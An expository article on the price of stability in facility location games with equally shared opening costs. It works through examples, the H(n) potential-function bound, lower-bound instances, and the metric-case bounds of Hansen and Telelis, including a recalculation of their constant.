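# The Price of Stability in Selfish Facility Location Games

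## Agents who choose facilities, and how the price of stability is defined

In a facility location game, several self-interested agents each choose a facility to use, and agents who choose the same facility split the cost of opening it. The facilities can be warehouses, clinics along a road, or servers that hold copies of a website. Because each agent considers only its own cost, the result can cost the group more than a central planner's solution would. An outcome is stable if no agent can save by changing only its own choice. The price of stability is the cost of the cheapest stable outcome divided by the cost of the planner's best outcome. A price of stability of 1 means that some stable outcome is as cheap as the planner's best, while 1.5 means that even the cheapest stable outcome costs 50% more.

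The planner's version is a classic problem in operations research. Opening few facilities saves on opening costs but leaves some agents with long journeys, and opening many does the reverse. Agents in the game face the same trade-off, but each considers only its own costs.

### The game

Hansen and Telelis (2008), in *On Pure and (approximate) Strong Equilibria of Facility Location Games*, set the game on a network. The agents are companies that distribute digital content, each with customers at one point of the network. Each company decides where to store copies of its files, weighing storage costs against the bandwidth costs and delay of reaching its customers. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Facility Assignment with Fair Cost Sharing*, study the same game on a straight line, which suits public infrastructure along a highway or computing resources on a computer's internal bus.

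There are n agents. Agent i sits at a fixed place u_i and needs service from one facility. Opening a facility at location v costs β_v, however many agents use it. Reaching v from u_i costs agent i a further d(u_i, v), the connection cost, which it pays alone. Each agent picks one location, s_i in the case of agent i, and the list of all the picks, s = (s_1, ..., s_n), is an outcome of the game. A facility opens as soon as one agent picks it, and it can hold any number of agents. If k agents, counting agent i itself, have picked location v, then agent i pays

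c_i(s) = d(u_i, v) + β_v / k.

The k users of facility v split its opening cost β_v equally, so each pays β_v / k. With an opening cost of 12, a lone user pays 12, each of two users pays 6, and each of four pays 3. An agent who joins a facility therefore lowers the other users' shares, and an agent who leaves raises them. Crowded roads have the opposite effect, because each additional driver slows the others.

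An opening cost can be shared in other ways, but there is a good argument for dividing it equally. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) point out in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* that equal division follows from the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value charges each member of a group the average amount that member would add to the total cost, taken over all the orders in which the group could assemble. For a single facility, the first agent to arrive adds all of β_v and later agents add nothing. Each of k agents comes first in 1/k of the orders, so each pays β_v / k.

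The k shares at a facility add up to exactly its opening cost, so the sum of all the agents' costs is

c(s) = Σ_i c_i(s) = Σ_i d(u_i, s_i) + Σ_v β_v,

where the last sum runs over the open facilities only. This is the social cost. It is also the bill that a planner would face for the same arrangement, every journey plus every open facility. The split settles who pays, and it drops out of the total.

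An agent's share of the opening cost affects whether it moves, even when the move leaves the total opening cost unchanged, so a selfish move can raise the social cost. Suppose an agent and two others share a facility that costs 12 to open, so each pays 4. Another facility, which also costs 12 to open, has five users, and traveling to it would cost the agent 1 more. If the agent moves, it becomes the sixth user and pays a share of 2 instead of 4, so it saves 1 overall. Both facilities stay open, so the social cost rises by 1, the agent's extra travel cost. The two agents left behind now pay 6 each instead of 4, a total increase of 4, while the mover saves 1 and its five new companions save 2 between them.

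### Stable outcomes and the two ratios

The social optimum s* is the outcome with the lowest social cost, whether or not the agents would stay in it. An equilibrium, in full a pure Nash equilibrium, is an outcome s in which every agent i has

c_i(s) ≤ c_i(s')

for every outcome s' that differs from s only in agent i's own choice. "Pure" means that each agent settles on one facility and does not choose at random. Since the inequality is weak, an agent that could do equally well elsewhere has no reason to move. An outcome can also be an equilibrium when several agents would gain by moving together, because the test is for one agent at a time. A game may have many equilibria, and as Ma and colleagues note, a theorem that Rosenthal proved in 1973 guarantees at least one in every game of this kind.

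With several equilibria to choose from, there are two natural comparisons with the optimum:

price of anarchy = (highest c(s) among the equilibria s) / c(s*)

price of stability = (lowest c(s) among the equilibria s) / c(s*)

*The Price of Anarchy*, a set of Harvard lecture notes by Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026), defines the price of anarchy as the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the cost of the optimum, and the price of stability as the same ratio for the best equilibrium. The price of stability is at least 1, because no equilibrium can cost less than the optimum, and it never exceeds the price of anarchy. The two are equal if the game has only one equilibrium. *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) also covers the case where the optimum costs nothing, setting the ratio to 1 if the equilibrium costs nothing too and to infinity otherwise.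 This case cannot occur in a facility game with positive opening costs.

Other modelling choices matter more. Judging an outcome by the cost of its worst-off agent instead of the sum of all agents' costs would change the ratios. One could also admit equilibria in which agents choose at random, but work on the price of stability mostly keeps to pure equilibria. Roughgarden and Tardos explain that a designer would propose the best equilibrium to agents who are then free to deviate from it, so the ratio can be read as the loss from decentralisation. A random mixture may produce outcomes that are not equilibria, so it is hard to see it as a single proposal.

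So far the ratios belong to a single instance, one game with definite places and costs. Most results concern a class of games, such as all instances with n agents, or all metric instances, those whose connection costs obey the triangle inequality, so that no detour is shorter than the direct way. Procaccia (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy*, the slides for the same Harvard lecture, fixes a class, an objective and a notion of equilibrium, and then takes the worst case:

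price of stability of a class = the supremum, over all instances in the class, of each instance's price of stability.

The price of stability of a class of games is the worst ratio over all games in the class, where each game's ratio is computed at its best equilibrium. It is defined as a supremum because in some classes the ratios approach a bound that no single game attains. One instance with ratio r proves that the price for its class is at least r, but an upper bound requires an argument that covers every instance.

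In some games the agents collect gains, as firms do when they compete for customers, and the social optimum is the outcome with the highest total. Roughgarden and Tardos still divide the equilibrium by the optimum in these games, which gives a ratio of at most 1. Shah (2022), in *Game Theory 2*, divides the optimum by the equilibrium instead, as does the University of Bonn's *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2020), so that 1 means no loss and a larger number means a larger loss, whether agents have costs or gains. Shah's example is the stag hunt. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, that hunter gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium with a total of 8, which is also the optimum, and both hunting hares is an equilibrium with a total of 2. The price of stability is therefore 8/8 = 1 and the price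 of anarchy is 8/2 = 4.

### Four agents and two sites

Hansen and Telelis give an instance with two sites, u and v, in which the price of anarchy equals the number of agents. In the four-agent version, all the agents live at u, opening a facility costs 12 at either site, and the distance between the sites is 9.

Suppose all four agents choose v. Each pays 9 for the journey and 3 as its share of the facility, or 12 in total. An agent that moved back to u would avoid the journey but pay 12 to open a facility there alone. Nobody gains by moving, so this is an equilibrium, with a total cost of 48. If all four stay at u, each pays 3 and the total is 12. An agent that left for v would pay 9 + 12 = 21, so this is an equilibrium too. It is also the social optimum, since at least one facility must open and either one costs 12. The price of stability is therefore 12/12 = 1.

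An agent can always get service at u for 12 or less, so no agent pays more than 12 in an equilibrium, and no equilibrium costs more than 48. The price of anarchy is 48/12 = 4.

| Agents at u | Agents at v | Cost to each agent at u | Cost to each agent at v | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 | – | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 21 | 33 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 15 | 42 |
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 51 |
| 0 | 4 | – | 12 | 48 |

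The outcomes in the middle rows are not stable, because any agent still at v would pay less at u. The bottom row is stable only because an agent that moved to u would pay the same as at v. If one agent did move, the other three would pay 13 each, and a second agent could then reduce its payment to 6 by moving to u.

The high ratio does not depend on this tie. At a distance of 8.9, each agent at v pays 11.9 and strictly prefers to stay, so the price of anarchy is 47.6/12, or about 3.97. At a distance of 9.1, each agent would pay 12.1 at v, so the bad equilibrium disappears and the price of anarchy falls to 1. The price of stability is 1 in every case.

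### Two agents and a facility worth sharing

In the four-agent instance, the planner's solution was stable, and the agents only had to find it. In an instance from Procaccia and colleagues, given here with small numbers, the planner's solution is unstable. Two agents can share a facility that costs 11 to open. Agent 1 also has a private facility that costs 10 to open, and agent 2 has one that costs 5. Each agent can connect to the shared facility and its own private one at no cost, but the cost of connecting to the other's private facility is prohibitively high.

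| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Social cost | Who would move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared | shared | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 | agent 2, to pay 5 |
| shared | private | 11 | 5 | 16 | agent 1, to pay 10 |
| private | shared | 10 | 11 | 21 | either agent |
| private | private | 10 | 5 | 15 | nobody |

Sharing is the social optimum, with a total cost of 11. But agent 2 can save 0.5 by leaving, and agent 1 would then have to pay the full 11, so it prefers its own facility at 10. The two private facilities cost 15 in total, and neither agent will return alone, since it would pay 11. Because this is the only equilibrium, the price of stability and the price of anarchy are both 15/11, about 1.36.

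Agent 2 saves 0.5 by leaving, which raises agent 1's cost by 4.5. Both would be better off if agent 1 paid agent 2 to stay, but the game has no side payments and costs must be split equally. The choice of objective also affects the ratio. Measured by the worst-off agent's cost, the optimum is 5.5 and the equilibrium is 10, a ratio of about 1.82.

The instance is not metric. If detours counted, agent 1 could reach agent 2's private facility at no cost through the shared facility and agent 2's location, and the two would share it for 5. Higher facility costs make the ratio slightly worse. With a shared facility at 101 and private ones at 100 and 50, the ratio is 150/101, close to the upper limit of 1.5 that a general bound on all such games gives for two agents.

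### Where the two measures came from

In *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) studied agents who send traffic over parallel links. They compared the load on the busiest link in the worst equilibrium with the lowest load possible. For example, if two agents with one unit of traffic each choose between two identical links by tossing a coin, which is an equilibrium, they choose the same link half the time. The busiest link then carries 1.5 units on average, while a planner could keep it to 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou called the ratio of the worst equilibrium to the optimum the coordination ratio. In 2001, Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy", which replaced the older term. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou also remarked that earlier research had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. They used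 the worst because they were interested in what a system loses when nobody coordinates it.

Interest in the best equilibrium returned with work on road traffic. Schulz and Stier-Moses (2003), in *On the performance of user equilibria in traffic networks*, analysed networks in which roads have limited capacity. Without such limits, all equilibria of the usual traffic model have the same total travel time, but Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) showed in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* that capacity limits can make these totals differ greatly. In an equilibrium of one of their examples, half of the traffic fills two narrow roads so that the other half has to take a detour of length M, for a total travel time of (M + 1)/2. The optimum has a total travel time of 3/2 for any M, and it is also an equilibrium. The price of anarchy therefore grows without limit as M does, while the price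 of stability of that network is 1.

Anshelevich and colleagues named the price of stability in 2004, in their work on agents who build a network together. Some of them had earlier called it the "optimistic price of anarchy". Hansen and Telelis then applied it to facility location, where agents share the cost of opening facilities but each pays its own connection cost.

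## A bound for every instance: the potential function proof

In the two-agent game with a shared facility at 11, the only equilibrium costs about 36% more than the optimum. The loss can be larger with more agents, but for n agents the price of stability is at most the harmonic number H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, whatever the opening and connection costs are. H(n) grows slowly, from 1.5 for two agents to about 2.08 for four, 5.19 for a hundred and 14.4 for a million, and it always lies between ln n and ln n + 1.

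The proof uses a potential function, which assigns a number to each outcome. When one agent changes its choice, the number changes by exactly that agent's gain or loss. Rosenthal used such a function to prove his existence theorem, and Monderer and Shapley later generalised the idea. Anshelevich and colleagues were the first of these to compare the cost of an equilibrium with the optimum.

### The potential function

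Write n_v for the number of agents who use facility v in outcome s. The potential of s is

Φ(s) = Σ_i d(u_i, s_i) + Σ_v β_v · H(n_v),

where the second sum runs over the open facilities. The social cost c(s) has the same connection costs, but in c(s) each open facility counts for β_v only, not β_v · H(n_v). A facility that costs 12 and has three users adds 12 to the social cost and 12 + 6 + 4 = 22 to the potential. The 22 is what the users would have paid in all if they had arrived one at a time, and each had paid an equal share on arrival with no refunds afterwards. Nobody actually pays this amount, and the agents need not know that Φ exists.

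Suppose agent i leaves facility v, which has k users including agent i, and joins facility w, which has j users before it arrives. Its own cost changes by

[d(u_i, w) + β_w/(j+1)] − [d(u_i, v) + β_v/k].

The connection costs in Φ change by d(u_i, w) − d(u_i, v). The term for w grows from β_w · H(j) to β_w · H(j+1), an increase of β_w/(j+1). The term for v shrinks from β_v · H(k) to β_v · H(k−1), a decrease of β_v/k. Nothing else in Φ changes, so Φ and the agent's cost change by the same amount. If H(0) = 0, the calculation also covers an agent who opens an unused facility or closes one by leaving it.

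In the earlier example, an agent left a facility with three users for one with five, where both facilities cost 12 and the new one was 1 further away. The two opening terms in Φ go from 22 + 27.4 to 18 + 29.4, a fall of 2, and the extra distance adds 1. Φ therefore falls by 1, which is what the agent saves, although the social cost rises by 1. The two agents left behind pay higher shares and the five already at the new facility pay lower ones, but these changes do not affect Φ.

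### Why an equilibrium always exists

An agent moves only if moving lowers its cost, so every move lowers Φ. With n agents and m possible locations there are only m^n outcomes, and none can repeat in a sequence of improving moves because each move lowers Φ. The sequence must therefore end, and it can end only at an equilibrium, where no agent can lower its cost by moving. The outcome with the lowest Φ is always an equilibrium, since no move can lower Φ further.

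Other equilibria may exist at higher values of Φ. In the game with four agents at u, opening costs of 12 and a distance of 9 to v, the potential is 25 when all four agents choose u. It rises to 43, 54 and 61 as one, two and three of them choose v, and stays at 61 when all four do. The expensive outcome with all four at v is an equilibrium because one agent's return to u leaves Φ unchanged. At a distance of 8.9, it is still an equilibrium, but one agent's return to u raises Φ only from 60.6 to 60.7. The existence proof alone therefore gives no guarantee about cost.

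### From the potential to the price of stability

Let D(s) be the total connection cost of an outcome and F(s) its total opening cost, so that c(s) = D(s) + F(s). Every open facility has at least one user and at most n, and the harmonic number of its users therefore lies between 1 and H(n). This gives two inequalities:

c(s) ≤ Φ(s) and Φ(s) ≤ D(s) + H(n) · F(s).

Now place the agents at the social optimum s* and let them make improving moves, one agent at a time, until nobody can gain. Call the resulting equilibrium s. Then

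c(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*) ≤ D(s*) + H(n) · F(s*) ≤ H(n) · c(s*).

The second step holds because no move raised Φ. The other steps use the two inequalities and the fact that H(n) is at least 1. So some equilibrium costs at most H(n) times the optimum, and therefore the cheapest one does too. The proof doesn't depend on any assumption about distances, so it also covers non-metric instances.

*Price of Stability and Strong Nash Equilibria* (Kesselheim, 2018) gives the same proof for all games in which agents choose sets of resources and split the cost of each resource equally. For facilities on a line, Ma and colleagues begin with the outcome with the lowest Φ instead of following moves from the optimum. They state their bound as ln n, but their argument yields H(n). The bound ln n cannot be right for two agents, since ln 2 is about 0.69 and no equilibrium costs less than the optimum.

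The two starting points can lead to different equilibria. Suppose two agents can share a facility that costs 10, and each also has a private one that costs 6. If they share, each pays 5 and neither wants to leave, so the optimum is stable and the price of stability is 1. Using the private facilities costs 12 in total and is also an equilibrium, because an agent who switched to the shared facility alone would pay 10. The potential is 15 for sharing and 12 for the private facilities, so the more expensive equilibrium has the lowest Φ. Disser, Feldmann and colleagues (2012), in *Improving the H_k-Bound on the Price of Stability*, give a three-agent network game with a wider gap. The optimum is again an equilibrium, but the outcome with the lowest potential costs 1.634 times as much. The H(n) bound holds for every outcome that minimises Φ, whereas the price of stability depends only on the cheapest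 equilibrium.

Anshelevich and colleagues also state the argument in a general form. If c(s) ≤ A · Φ(s) and Φ(s) ≤ B · c(s) for every outcome s, the price of stability is at most A · B. In the basic game, A is 1 and B is H(n).

The same values hold for facilities with economies of scale, where each additional user may raise the total cost, but by no more than the previous user did. The potential then adds up the equal shares at one user, two users and so on up to k. These shares never rise as users join, so each of the k terms is at least the current share, and their sum is at least the facility's current cost. The total cost with j users is also no higher than the current cost, so the term for j users is at most the current cost divided by j, and the sum is at most H(k) times the current cost.

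The bound is weaker when crowding causes delay. Suppose each of the k users of a facility also suffers a delay of a · k. Their total delay is a · k², while the potential contains a · (1 + 2 + ... + k) = a · k(k+1)/2, which is more than half of that total. A is therefore 2, and the bound becomes 2H(n).

### How much of the cost the bound multiplies

In the chain of inequalities, H(n) multiplies only the opening cost of the optimum. If opening costs make up a fraction θ of the optimum's total, the bound is

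price of stability ≤ 1 + θ · (H(n) − 1).

| Agents | Opening costs 10% of the optimum | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.11 | 1.54 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 1.42 | 3.09 | 5.19 |
| 10,000 | 1.88 | 5.39 | 9.79 |

When travel accounts for most of the optimum's cost, the bound is close to 1, so the cheapest equilibrium must be nearly optimal. The term for facility v in Φ(s*) contains the harmonic number of v's own user count, so the bound can replace n with the size of the largest group sharing a facility in the optimum. If the optimum spreads 10,000 agents over clinics with at most four users each, the price of stability is at most H(4), or about 2.08.

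High opening costs weaken the bound, but the best equilibrium may still cost no more than the optimum. When all four agents live at u, the optimal cost is all opening cost and the bound is 2.08, yet the price of stability is 1. Kesselheim proves that it is always 1 in cost-sharing games where all agents have the same options. The same reasoning applies when all agents live in one place. The planner sends all n agents to the facility with the lowest d + β/n, the connection cost plus an nth share of the opening cost. An agent who left for an unused facility would pay its whole opening cost, and so could not do better.

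### Four defections

Anshelevich and colleagues give an instance whose price of stability can be made as close to H(n) as one likes. They describe it as a network, but it also works with facilities. All n agents can use a shared facility that costs 1 + ε to open, where ε is a small positive number, and agent i also has a private facility that costs 1/i to open. Each agent can reach the shared facility and its own private one at no cost, and the other private facilities are again prohibitively expensive to reach.

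With four agents and ε = 0.01, the private facilities cost 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. In the optimum, everyone shares one facility, at a total cost of 1.01.

| Users of the shared facility | Each user's share | Next to leave | Its private cost | Social cost | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2525 | agent 4 | 0.2500 | 1.0100 | 2.1042 |
| 3 | 0.3367 | agent 3 | 0.3333 | 1.2600 | 2.1017 |
| 2 | 0.5050 | agent 2 | 0.5000 | 1.5933 | 2.0983 |
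| 1 | 1.0100 | agent 1 | 1.0000 | 2.0933 | 2.0933 |
| 0 | – | nobody | – | 2.0833 | 2.0833 |

Agent 4 leaves to save 0.0025. This raises the others' shares just enough to make agent 3 leave, and so on down to agent 1. The agents' savings at the time they move total about 0.02, while the social cost rises from 1.01 to 25/12 ≈ 2.0833. Φ falls at every step by the mover's saving. Because Φ started at about twice the social cost, the social cost could double while Φ fell.

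The last row is the only equilibrium. If k agents use the shared facility, the highest-numbered of them is at least agent k. That agent's private facility costs at most 1/k, which is less than its share, (1 + ε)/k, so it gains by leaving. Therefore no equilibrium uses the shared facility. For n agents, the price of stability of this instance is H(n)/(1 + ε), which approaches H(n) as ε goes to 0, so no bound smaller than H(n) can hold for all instances with n agents.

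Detours would undo this example, as they would the two-agent game: all four agents would share agent 4's facility for a total of 1/4.

### The same growth with equal opening costs

The price of stability can grow logarithmically even when every facility costs the same to open, so the loss does not depend on the graded prices of the private facilities. Hansen and Telelis show this with an instance that has two facilities, A and B, which each cost 1. Half of the agents live at B and use the facility there. The other half can connect to A for a tiny cost ε each, or to B at costs that differ from agent to agent. All other connections are prohibitively expensive.

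With four agents in each half and ε = 0.01, the optimum opens both facilities and costs 2.04. Each agent's connection cost to B is just low enough that the agent moves there from A when its turn comes.

| Agent that moves from A to B | Its connection cost to B | It paid at A | It pays at B | Social cost after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.260 | 0.250 | 2.080 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.343 | 0.333 | 2.237 |
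| 3 | 0.357 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 2.584 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1.010 | 1.000 | 2.449 |

Agent 1 moves from A to B because its share of the facility cost falls from a quarter to a fifth, which outweighs a slightly longer journey. Agent 2 would then pay a third of the cost at A but only a sixth at B, so it accepts an even longer journey. Eventually everyone uses B. This is the only equilibrium, because whenever some agents remain at A, the lowest-numbered of them gains by leaving. It costs 2.449, of which 1 is for the facility and 1.449 is for journeys, and the price of stability is 2.449/2.04, or 1.20.

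In the example with private facilities, the equilibrium opens four facilities when one would be enough. Here it opens only one, while the planner would open two, and the entire loss is in connection cost.

With m agents in each half, the connection costs to B add up to 2H(m) − H(2m), which grows like ln m. For 2,000 agents and a negligible ε, the equilibrium costs 7.79 and the optimum costs 2, so the ratio is about 3.9. The upper bound H(2,000) is 8.18. Since the ratio stays near half of the bound as m grows, the instance determines the rate of growth for equal opening costs but not the exact constant.

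This instance also violates the triangle inequality. Agent 4 pays 0.875 to connect directly to B, but a route through A and agent 1's location would cost only 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.07. Metric connection costs would rule out such a gap, and for metric instances a constant bound replaces H(n).

### Facility location as a network design game

In a network design game, agents choose paths through a network and split the cost of each link with its other users. Hansen and Telelis turn facility location into such a game by adding a sink node t that every agent must reach. A new link from each location v to t costs β_v, which its users split equally. The original links carry only connection costs, which each agent pays in full. An agent at u_i travels to some location v and then takes the link from v to t, so choosing a path means choosing a facility.

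For non-metric instances, the links must be directed from agents to facilities and from facilities to t. Otherwise an agent could avoid an expensive direct link by combining several cheap ones, which would change the game.

Ma and colleagues treat each connection between an agent and a facility as a separate resource. Only one agent can use each of these resources, so an equal split assigns that agent the whole cost. Every cost in the facility game is then split equally, and the general form of the potential applies directly. A resource with one user contributes its cost times H(1) = 1, so connection costs enter Φ without a harmonic factor.

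The reduction extends a network design bound to facility location. Anshelevich and colleagues showed that the H(n) bound still holds when each agent pays, in addition to its shares, a private cost that depends on its own choice. The connection cost is such a cost. Rodrigues, Xavier and Schäfer (2019) also note in *On Fair Cost Facility Location Games with Non-singleton Players* that the network result extends to facility location when each player has a single client.

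A bad facility instance is also a bad network instance, although H(n) was already known to be the exact bound for networks with one-way links. Hansen and Telelis note as a weakness that the potential argument makes no use of the network's structure. It depends on what each facility costs and how many agents use it, so it gives the same H(n) for a game on a straight line as for one with arbitrary connection costs.

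### Worst cases and typical cases

The bound holds for every instance, and the examples of defecting agents show that a much lower one would not. Neither result indicates how often large losses occur, because that depends on which instances are common, and a worst-case proof includes no assumption about this.

The average price of stability can be well below the worst case. Suppose two agents can share a facility that costs 1, and the costs of their private facilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the private costs sum to 1 or less, using the private facilities is optimal and stable. If both are at least 1/2, sharing is optimal and stable. In the remaining quarter of cases, sharing is optimal but one agent prefers to leave. The price of stability is then the sum of the private costs, which averages 7/6 in those cases. Over all cases the average price is 1 + (1/4)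 · (1/6), or about 1.04, against a worst case of 1.5. The average depends on the distribution. If one private facility always cost slightly less than 1/2 and the other slightly less than 1, nearly every instance would be close to the worst case.

A small change in cost can also remove the loss entirely. In the game with four agents and private facilities costing 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the price of stability is 2.06 when the shared facility costs 1.01. If the shared facility costs 1 or less, agent 4's share is at most 1/4, no agent gains by leaving, and the price of stability drops to 1. If it costs 1.5, all four agents still end up with private facilities, but the optimum is more expensive, so the price of stability falls only to 1.39.

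## When distances obey the triangle inequality: a constant bound

The instances whose price of stability grows like ln n all violate the triangle inequality. Hansen and Telelis proved in 2008 that for metric instances, which satisfy it, the price of stability is at most 2.36 for any number of agents. They also proved a lower bound of 1.45 and computed values that rise to about 1.77 as their instance grows. Opening costs may differ between locations, but each agent must count equally when those costs are split.

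For five or fewer agents, H(n) is still the better upper bound, since H(5) is about 2.28. From six agents on, the constant 2.36 is lower, and for a million agents it replaces an H(n) of about 14.4.

### Four agents on a road

A road runs from a hub at kilometre 0 to a village at kilometre 12, and travel costs 1 per kilometre. A facility costs almost nothing to open at the hub and 12.04 in the village. Four agents live at kilometres 7.5, 8, 9 and 12. In the social optimum they all use the village facility, which costs 12.04 to open plus 11.5 for travel, or 23.54 in total.

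| Next to leave | Users in the village before it leaves | It pays in the village | It pays at the hub | Social cost after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent at km 7.5 | 4 | 7.51 | 7.50 | 26.54 |
| agent at km 8 | 3 | 8.01 | 8.00 | 30.54 |
| agent at km 9 | 2 | 9.02 | 9.00 | 36.54 |
| agent at km 12 | 1 | 12.04 | 12.00 | 36.50 |

The only equilibrium has everyone at the hub, because whichever village user lives nearest the hub always gains by leaving. The price of stability is 36.5/23.54, or about 1.55.

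With arbitrary connection costs, all four agents could reach the village facility at no cost, and the ratio could come close to H(4), about 2.08, as it did with the four private facilities. If the costs are distances, agents who can all reach the village at no cost live in the same place, so the price of stability is 1.

For agents to leave one after another at growing cost, they must live in different places, most of them some distance from the village. The optimum's cost includes their journeys to the village. The constant bound is proved by working out how long these journeys must be.

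### What each departure can cost

Like the proof of the H(n) bound, Hansen and Telelis's proof follows the agents' moves from the social optimum to an equilibrium. For a facility v that is open in the optimum, g is the number of agents who use it there and r is the number of those agents who never leave.

Suppose an agent leaves facility v when k agents, including itself, are using it. It moves only if its new journey and new share of the opening cost together cost no more than its old journey plus β_v/k. If its destination is already open and v stays open, the social cost rises only by the extra journey, which is less than β_v/k. If the agent opens a new facility and v stays open, the social cost rises by the full opening cost plus the extra journey, which together are at most β_v/k. When the last agent leaves, v closes and the social cost does not rise.

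The first departure therefore adds at most β_v/g, the next at most β_v/(g−1), and so on. Together the departures from v add at most

β_v · (1/g + 1/(g−1) + ... + 1/(r+1)) = β_v · (H(g) − H(r)).

An agent may move more than once, and each move can raise the social cost. Hansen and Telelis track these increases to bound their total. When an agent joins a facility as its fifth user, it pays a fifth of the opening cost, which reduces the extra distance it will accept. If it leaves while there are still five users, the increase is at most that fifth, so the two moves together add no more than the original β_v/k. If agents leave in some other order, they swap labels, and the proof assigns the increases to the labels rather than to the agents.

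The potential function Φ gives the total more quickly. Φ never rises along the way, so total connection cost increases by at most the net fall in the terms β_v · H(n_v). A facility with g users at the start and at least r at the end contributes at most β_v · (H(g) − H(r)) to that fall. A newly opened facility's term rises from zero to at least its opening cost, so the falls in the other terms bound the new opening costs plus the increase in connection cost.

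The argument so far holds for any connection costs. If only one agent stays at v, the increase can be as large as β_v · (H(g) − 1).

### Why early leavers must live far away

The triangle inequality now gives a lower bound on the journeys in the optimum. Let x_i be the distance from agent i to v. Agent i leaves v for v' when k agents are there, and agent j is one of the r who stay. Agent j could have followed agent i. By the triangle inequality, its journey to v' would have been no longer than a trip to v, from there to agent i's home, and on to v'. Since j stayed,

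x_j + β_v/r ≤ x_j + x_i + (i's journey to v' + i's share there).

Agent i gained by moving, so the expression in brackets is at most x_i + β_v/k. Substituting this and cancelling x_j gives β_v/r ≤ 2x_i + β_v/k, or

x_i ≥ ½ · (β_v/r − β_v/k).

Suppose a facility costs 12 to open and has four agents using it, one of whom stays. The first agent to leave must live at least ½ · (12 − 3) = 4.5 from the facility, the second at least 4 and the third at least 3. The agents on the road live at exactly these distances.

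The step from i to j assumes that v' still has as many users when j decides as when i arrived. Hansen and Telelis let the agents of one facility move consecutively and treat this order as no real restriction. They can choose the order because bounding the price of stability requires only one good equilibrium. But the proof is least complete here, because they do not discuss an agent who first wants to leave v in a later round, after v' has lost some users.

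Adding up the minimum distances of all the leavers gives the least that v and its users can cost in the optimum:

cost in the optimum ≥ β_v + (β_v/2) · [(g − r)/r − (H(g) − H(r))].

### From the two estimates to 2.36

Write y for g/r, the number of original users per agent who stays, and L for H(g) − H(r). The optimum's cost for the group is then at least (β_v/2) · (1 + y − L), and the moves add at most β_v · L. The ratio of final to optimal cost is therefore at most

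(1 + y + L) / (1 + y − L).

Hansen and Telelis estimate L from the fact that H(m) always lies between 0.5 + ln m and 1 + ln m. This gives L ≤ 0.5 + ln y, and the ratio is at most

(1.5 + y + ln y) / (0.5 + y − ln y).

They maximise this function of one variable numerically and get 2.36, at y ≈ 2.47, where about 40% of the users stay. The bound holds for each facility in the optimum separately, and every agent belongs to exactly one of them, so it also holds for the whole instance.

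If every agent leaves v, there is no stayer j to compare with, so Hansen and Telelis use the largest burden that any leaver accepts, where a burden is the agent's extra journey plus its new share. If no burden exceeds β_v/g, the group ends up paying no more than in the optimum. Otherwise they write the largest burden as β_v/r. The last r agents to leave then accept at most β_v/r each, or β_v in total. Closing the facility saves exactly β_v, so the group's cost is no higher than if these r agents had stayed, and the earlier calculation applies. On the road, the largest burden is about 12, so r is 1 and y is 4.

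The paper's theorem has its inequality reversed. It reads c(s*) ≤ 2.36 · c(s), which is trivially true because the optimum s* costs no more than any equilibrium. The proof and the following corollary establish the intended bound, c(s) ≤ 2.36 · c(s*).

### An instance with a ratio near 1.77

For the lower bound, Hansen and Telelis use 2n agents and an opening cost of 1 everywhere. Half of the agents are at a central node. The others form √n groups of √n agents, each around its own facility. With n = 100, there are 100 agents at the centre and ten groups of ten. The optimum opens all 1 + √n facilities. As n grows, the central facility's opening cost becomes a negligible part of the total cost, and each user's share of that opening cost also becomes negligible.

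Each group resembles the four agents on the road. A fraction p of its members live at the group's facility, and the rest live between it and the centre, at distances for which the inequality for x_i holds with equality. The members nearest the centre leave first, and each departure raises the share each remaining member pays to just above the next agent's extra journey. When only the fraction p is left, they all leave too, because their journeys cost almost 1 in total and closing the facility saves 1. All 2n agents end up using the central facility. Outcomes in which only some members of a group have left are cheaper, but they are unstable because the next agent gains by leaving.

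Hansen and Telelis again replace harmonic numbers by logarithms, this time rounding in the direction that lowers the bound, and find that the ratio exceeds 1.45 in the limit, at p ≈ 0.18. They also compute the ratio directly for particular values of n, searching for the best p, and get 1.525 at n = 100, 1.691 at n = 1,000, 1.746 at n = 10,000, 1.769 at a million and 1.772 at a hundred million. They report the best choice as r = 0.27√n, where r is the number of agents in a group who leave one by one. But 0.27 must be the share of the group that leaves last, because r = 0.27√n would give a ratio of only about 1.31 for large n.

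Each of these values comes from a specific instance, so apart from rounding it is a lower bound. The last one shows that the price of stability for metric instances is above 1.77, well over the 1.45 derived algebraically. Computing more such values can't rule out a worse metric instance. Hansen and Telelis wrote that they believed 1.77 to be the true value, because replacing harmonic numbers with logarithms loosens their upper bound.

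### Recalculating both bounds

That loss is easy to remove. L is the sum 1/(r+1) + ... + 1/g, and each term 1/k is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between k − 1 and k. The sum is therefore at most ln(g/r), with no added constant. If nobody leaves v, L is zero and there is no loss, but the estimate 0.5 + ln y still gives a bound of 1.67 on the ratio.

With L ≤ ln y, the upper bound becomes the maximum of

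(1 + y + ln y) / (1 + y − ln y).

The maximum occurs at y ≈ 3.59, where ln y = 1 + 1/y, and equals (y + 1)/(y − 1) ≈ 1.772. The case in which everyone leaves gives no larger value, even if the largest burden falls between β_v/(r+1) and β_v/r, a possibility the paper does not address.

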